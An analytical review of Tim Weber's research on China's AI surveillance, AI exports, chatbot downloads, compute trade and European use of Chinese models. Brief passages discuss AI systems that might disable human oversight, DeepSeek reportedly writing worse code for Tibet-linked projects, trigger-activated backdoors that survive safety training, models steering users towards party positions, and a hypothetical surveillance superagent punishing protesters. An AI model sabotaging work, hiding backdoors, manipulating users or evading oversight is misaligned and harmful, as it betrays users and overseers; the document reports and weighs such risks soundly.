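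In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Journal of Democracy, October 2025), Weber describes a system that is growing beyond single cities and needs fewer people to run it. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million inhabitants, were the first to share data across provincial borders. Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million, followed. Weber concludes that the Communist Party can monitor more than 20% of China's population on a pair of screens, and he expects a national command centre soon. National leaders want this partly because it would stop local officials from hiding riots or exaggerating their successes.

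The 20% figure matches the combined population of the two regions. It doesn't measure how many people officials can follow, or how closely. Weber himself writes that police software often doesn't work with other services in the same city, and that information from Tibet still passes through layers of bureaucrats.

His main example of automation is a city management system that Lenovo introduced in March 2025. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in areas such as transport, commerce and public security, and a "superagent" coordinates them. The system can execute decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. People there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions.

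Weber then imagines a police officer telling the superagent to make sure a protest doesn't happen again. The superagent identifies the protesters, bars them from public transport for two days and warns their friends to avoid them. He calls the scenario hypothetical and gives no example of a city doing this.

He also describes Bin Xiaoxin, a humanoid robot that police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced in March 2025 to work alongside drones, other robots and driverless cars. Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. In a new reply to Pei, Weber accepts that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and that China's surveillance still needs people for this, but he expects robots to take over much of the work. Pei's objection holds for now, but it would be much weaker if that happened, because foreign buyers would also need fewer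 trained officers.

### How Weber finds his evidence

When He Liu asked how anyone could know what such a secretive government uses, Weber named three kinds of source. Procurement files used to show exactly which systems a city's police had bought or maintained, but they had become harder to find. Leaks are common because Chinese organisations protect their data badly. Weber relies most on announcements in which companies advertise what they have supplied to particular police departments. The same products often go on sale abroad a few years later, so he watches the Chinese market to predict exports.

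These announcements are good evidence that a product exists and that a company claims to have sold it, but weaker evidence that it works, since companies have every reason to exaggerate. This weakness matters most for Weber's claim that surveillance prevents protests. When He asked for proof, Weber acknowledged that nobody can say the technology stopped a protest that never took place, but he thought it must have some effect because governments keep buying it and seem to believe it makes protests less likely.

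He Liu then asked whether a protest that goes ahead means that predictive policing has failed. Weber said that the authorities tolerate small protests and save their officers for serious ones. That is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because the system could be working whether or not a protest happens. A fairer test would compare similar cities before and after they installed a city brain, which Weber does not do.

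### AI and the survival of autocrats

In the same interview, He Liu raised the possibility that an AI as capable as people at every mental task, and loyal to the party's values, could succeed Xi Jinping and keep the party in power permanently. Weber thought autocrats faced many other risks first. Even with all their data, they misjudge situations, as Chinese leaders did when their zero-covid policy provoked protests they hadn't expected. AI could not yet prevent such mistakes, he said, and it still had little physical presence. He expected a more serious threat from embodied AI, once highly capable systems could control robots.

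Weber held this view in mid-2025, and his remarks on what AI could do apply to the systems of that time, but his point about misjudgement holds for as long as people make the decisions. He also thought data already strengthened the regime in some ways. Complaints submitted through city apps give leaders the honest information from below that earlier dictatorships lacked. Officials who say they are only following the data are harder to blame, which might make it easier to replace a leader without changing policy.

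By October he had added another example of misjudgement. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling the 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. Officials could watch the rides on cameras and drones for weeks, but the rides' popularity still surprised them, and they abruptly shut the rides down in November. Weber thinks China's leaders must either leave security decisions to people, who will keep making mistakes, or hand them to AI systems that nobody fully understands and that might disable human oversight of them.

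He ends the article by predicting that the regime will remain vulnerable to human unpredictability and official blunders, however much AI surveillance it uses. The covid protests and the night rides are good evidence that surveillance doesn't save leaders from their own bad decisions, but much weaker evidence about a future in which AI makes those decisions, because people were in charge in both cases.

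## Work on China's AI exports and on Taiwan in 2026

In 2026 Weber shifted his attention from the surveillance equipment and city brains that China sells to governments towards the Chinese chatbots on people's phones, the Chinese models that companies build into their products, and the chips that run them.

Weber's current title is probably senior research fellow in DGAP's Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology. DGAP, his employer, lists him that way in a profile last updated in April, as does a July 2026 press release from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, *China Expands Its Global AI Power*. Undated pages at two other institutes, CEPA in Washington and the European Democracy Hub, give his title as senior associate fellow, as did his own bylines in March 2026, while he was in Taipei. He is also a China Foresight Associate at LSE IDEAS, the LSE's foreign policy think tank.

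Weber leads a DGAP project on China's AI exports, and the German Federal Foreign Office funds the project. According to DGAP's *China's AI Exports*, it aims to find out which AI products China exports, how the state helps and which regions it targets. Its current focus areas include embodied AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world), AI diplomacy and competition. DGAP also wants the project to alert Germany and Europe to Chinese activity and help them compete, so its publications combine research with advocacy.

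### A mesh network for Taiwan

During his three-month fellowship in Taipei, Weber studied how Taiwan could stay connected if China attacked it (*Taiwan's Resilience in the Face of China's Cyber Challenge*, 2026). He and Myf Ma, a human rights researcher, presented the paper's main proposal in the *Taipei Times* in March 2026.

Taiwan relies on 15 international and 10 domestic undersea cables for more than 90% of its internet traffic, and they are damaged seven or eight times a year on average, according to the German broadcaster DW. Weber expects an attacker to cut the cables. Missiles could also hit the exchange points that connect networks inside Taiwan, which would cut people off even from others on the island. Satellites would help rescue workers, but they can't serve millions of city dwellers at once, and foreign companies control them. The vehicles that carry satellite dishes to a disaster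 area are few and easy to attack.

Weber and Ma propose what they say would be the world's first national mesh network, to be used as a last resort. Each device in a mesh network passes messages directly to others nearby, which pass them on until they reach the recipient. The devices can be smartphones or small battery-powered radios that pair with a phone over Bluetooth. They need no cable, phone mast or central server, and an attacker would have to destroy a great many of them to shut down the network. Protesters in Hong Kong have used mesh networks.

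The network would carry only text, which Weber thinks is enough for essential government announcements. He estimates that the west coast cities, from Keelung to Kaohsiung, would probably need hundreds of thousands of handheld devices, while the east coast would need longer-range ones, ideally on roofs. To prevent congestion, 80 to 90% of devices would only receive messages. An enemy could jam the signals or send false announcements, so he recommends frequency-hopping radios and cryptography that proves who sent a message. Many current manufacturers are Chinese, but he thinks Taiwan could easily make the devices itself.

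Part of this already exists. Officials in Yunlin County used 118 devices running Meshtastic, an open-source mesh system, in an August drill, and worked with enthusiasts to find equipment from outside China's supply chain. The news site Domino Theory reported the drill and interviewed Ching Fu-hsiang, a drone engineer, about the system's limits. The radios can reach dozens of kilometres in open country, but they work poorly beyond 200 metres in dense cities. That is a serious problem for a plan that relies on handheld devices there, especially if most of them don't relay messages. A single device on the Taipei 101 skyscraper covers much of the capital, which suggests that rooftop relays would matter as much in the west as in the east. Weber doesn't estimate the network's cost or how many messages it could carry.

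Who should run the network is also disputed. Liu Yu-hsi, who sits on a presidential committee on civil defence, told Domino Theory that a government network would have to put military and emergency traffic first. She wants a separate civilian network with relay stations at places such as churches. Weber and Ma want people to be able to hear from the government and to reach each other, and her objection applies only to the second aim.

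The Taiwan paper adds to Weber's account of Chinese surveillance by arguing that it makes China easier to hack. End-to-end encryption is uncommon there, and researchers have found backdoors in software that companies use to pay local taxes. As a result, both the Communist Party and foreign intelligence services, including Taiwan's, can read sensitive messages. The argument is plausible, but Weber doesn't measure the difference in vulnerability between the two countries, and he acknowledges that Chinese hackers have breached Taiwanese networks many times.

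### Chatbot downloads

In July 2026 the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is publicly funded and closely linked to Germany's liberal FDP, published Weber's study of AI chatbots. He counted Google Play Store downloads of selected apps from each app's launch to the end of April 2026. The percentages below are calculated from his totals.

| Origin | Main apps | Downloads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
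| United States | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Grok, Meta AI, Character.ai | 1.35 billion | 87% |
| China | Dola, DeepSeek, Qwen | 205 million | 13% |
| Europe | Vibe (formerly Le Chat), from the French company Mistral | 1.26 million | under 0.1% |

The Chinese share varies widely by country. It is 47% in the Philippines, 38% in Indonesia and Peru, 30% in Mexico, 28% in Malaysia and 27% in Argentina, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's summary of its study *America Leads, China Is Catching Up, Europe Is Falling Behind*. Chinese apps are ahead of American ones in Russia and Belarus, where ChatGPT and other American services are unavailable or restricted. Almost 87% of Vibe's downloads come from the EU, but even in France more people download Grok than Vibe.

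Most of China's download total comes from Dola, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Dola has 144 million downloads, against 58 million for the much more famous DeepSeek. ByteDance advertised Dola heavily on social media, including TikTok, and ran more than 400 different advertisements in Mexico in October 2025 alone. A company that owns a popular platform can use it to launch new products, but Mistral has no such platform.

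Weber uses these figures to update his idea of technospheres, or technological spheres of influence. *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports* (Weber, 2026) argues that foreign control used to be "dumb", because a hacked machine only followed instructions, whereas an AI system can decide for itself how to serve the interests of the country it comes from. His example is DeepSeek. According to the security company CrowdStrike, it wrote faulty code more often when a project had a connection to Tibet. Weber's explanation is that the Communist Party tells companies to align their models with its values, and the models then apply those values wherever they see fit.

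The second step is conjecture, because a higher error rate doesn't show that anyone intended the errors. Training a model to avoid the subject of Tibet might accidentally make it write worse code for Tibetan projects, though the user gets faulty code whether or not anyone intended it.

Weber advises Europe to form partnerships with countries such as South Korea and Canada to make up for its lack of leading models, and to prepare for competition in embodied AI. He argues that Europe has already lost the chatbot market but is strong in robotics, so it starts the next contest from a better position. But he also expects the apps that control robots to help decide who wins. The chatbot download figures show that Europe is weak in this kind of software, but they can't show whether good robots would make up for it.

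### What downloads leave out

The figures count downloads, so they don't measure how many people still use an app. This matters for Dola because heavy advertising can attract people who try an app and drop it. The figures also exclude iPhones and people who use a chatbot in a browser. The 47% "market share" that the press release reports for the Philippines is a share of downloads of the selected apps.

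The study's biggest omission is models inside other products. Dola and DeepSeek account for all but about 3 million of the Chinese downloads, so Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, hardly appears. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that developers downloaded a single Qwen model more than 9.5 million times in October and November 2025. In the first half of that year, it adds, 39% of all adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on a Qwen model.

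Ranking models by developer usage also gives a very different result. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. In the largest category of software work, however, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and its nearest Chinese rival 10.1%. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet, reports these figures, including the less flattering ones on spending. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Weber's count probably understates China's reach among developers, and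 it is weak evidence of which country's models people pay for.

### Chips and Southeast Asia

At the end of July 2026, Weber and Michael Laha published *Marginalizing Europe*, a DGAP policy brief on compute (the chips and other hardware that AI systems need). The brief uses Chinese customs records to compare trade in four categories of goods in 2021 and 2025. China's exports of these goods reached 1.603 trillion yuan (€206.5 billion) in 2025. Its imports were still larger, at 2.642 trillion yuan, but its deficit had shrunk by 6.3% since 2021.

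| Goods | Rise in exports, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 177 billion yuan (36%) |
| Processing chips | 171 billion yuan (50%) |
| Computer parts and accessories | 68 billion yuan (about 30%) |
| Computers | 15 billion yuan (11%) |

The brief presents some of these numbers carelessly. Its table labels the sums as export totals for 2025, but they add up to 431 billion yuan, almost exactly the overall increase. The summary gives export growth as 43.5%, but the totals in the brief give 37%. Weber and Laha acknowledge that higher prices account for part of the growth.

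Of the 17 countries they checked, Vietnam bought the most Chinese compute, 205 billion yuan's worth in 2025, followed by Malaysia with 97 billion, the United States with 54 billion and India with 53 billion. India surprised them because its government has restricted Chinese technology. The four countries together account for only about a quarter of China's compute exports, and the 17 don't include Hong Kong, Taiwan or South Korea, so Vietnam may not be the largest buyer overall.

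Weber and Laha conclude from this that Vietnam and Malaysia are probably already in China's sphere of influence for compute. They want Europe to bring Southeast Asia into a European supply network, and to prioritize the Balkans, Eastern Europe, North Africa and possibly the Middle East for its AI exports. They worry that Europe could otherwise diversify away from China only to depend on countries that depend on China. As an example of the security risk, they cite a Malaysian and a Chinese company's plan to buy Lumileds, a Dutch maker of automotive semiconductors. The United States blocked the purchase.

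The trade data support a narrower conclusion. Weber and Laha acknowledge that many of these goods go to Vietnam and Malaysia for minor processing and then on to the United States, which lets China avoid American tariffs. A chip that passes through a Vietnamese factory is evidence that Vietnam has a place in China's supply chain, but not that Vietnamese companies run their AI on Chinese hardware or that China influences how Vietnam governs technology. The trade categories also include keyboards, hard disks and chips for other uses, and AI hardware isn't listed separately in the customs records.

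The figures for Germany fit the title poorly. China's compute surplus with Germany fell from about €1.1 billion in 2021 to €350 million in 2025 because German sales of processing chips to China grew so much. Weber and Laha accept that Germany and other European countries don't depend excessively on Chinese chips. They worry about competition in third countries, where Chinese companies benefit from larger subsidies, which equaled 8% of revenue in 2024, against 4% for companies in European OECD countries. This worry is reasonable, but the brief has no figures for Europe's exports to Southeast Asia, so it can't show that China is pushing Europe out.

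### Whether Europe should use Chinese models

Weber's latest publication for the project is *China's AI sweeps into Europe*. According to DGAP's summary, Chinese AI models are rapidly gaining ground in Europe, which raises concerns about dependence, data security and digital sovereignty.

The evidence on how fast Chinese AI models are spreading is mixed. IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China* (2026) reports that only 2% of German companies use DeepSeek and 1% use Qwen. But a large German technology company recently dropped Mistral for Chinese open models, according to a Politico report repeated in Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026). Surveys may also miss some use, because the licences of many Chinese models don't require companies to disclose that their products contain them.

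The Economist made the opposing case in a January 2026 editorial, *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it*. It accepted that the risks were real but thought Europe would lose more by refusing the models, which it considered nearly as good as the best American ones and much cheaper. It argued that European companies could run them on their own servers, which keeps the data at home, and could go on using them if the developer went bankrupt. The models would also give Europe a fallback if the Trump administration cut it off from American AI.

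Something similar happened five months later, in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable the models more widely. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to ASPI's *US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* (2026). Weber's app study uses the episode to argue against relying on any single foreign provider. Jürgen Seitz, a professor at Offenburg University, concluded that Europe should run Chinese open models on European servers while it develops its own, a position closer to The Economist's.

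Chinese supply isn't guaranteed either. In July the Chinese government talked with its AI companies about limiting overseas access, according to a Reuters report cited in Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. A ban couldn't remove a model that a European company had already downloaded, but it could stop the company from getting the next version. The downloaded model would still serve as insurance, but it would become less valuable as it aged.

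Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy replied directly to The Economist in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*. He warned that a developer can hide a backdoor in a model that survives later safety training and activates only on a certain trigger, for example during a crisis over Taiwan. The research he relies on shows that such backdoors are possible, but he gives no example of one in a Chinese model. He also thought that European open models such as Mistral's were good enough for most industrial work, though the German company that left Mistral evidently disagreed.

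There is much better evidence for political bias. Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project questioned models from ten companies in several languages, including some that companies outside China had built on Chinese models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency paid for the tests, but the researchers alone are responsible for them. They found no model completely free of official Chinese "information guidance", by which they mean steering people towards the party's view as well as withholding information. Qwen3's English answers aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang, but its Thai and Hindi answers cited Amnesty International's criticisms.

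The bias also remained after other companies adapted the models. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, built a model on Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek had similar problems. The downloadable version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed the official line more closely than the online chatbot, which could search foreign sources, though the chatbot sometimes broke off its answers.

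Seitz and The Economist propose running models on European servers, which protects the data but does not change the models' answers. Retraining can help, but it is expensive, and many developers do too little of it.

The tests were qualitative, however, and the questions about bias concerned China. They support Weber's warning about chatbots that answer questions about news or history, but they provide very little evidence about a model that sorts invoices in a factory. For software in power grids or other critical systems, the CrowdStrike result is more worrying than the propaganda, and a company would need to test the code.

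Stanciuc reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is examining a couple of Chinese open models, and that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is comparing Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. An official said that safety and security weren't the main focus of the centre's study, so it may not reveal much about hidden behaviour. The Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work.
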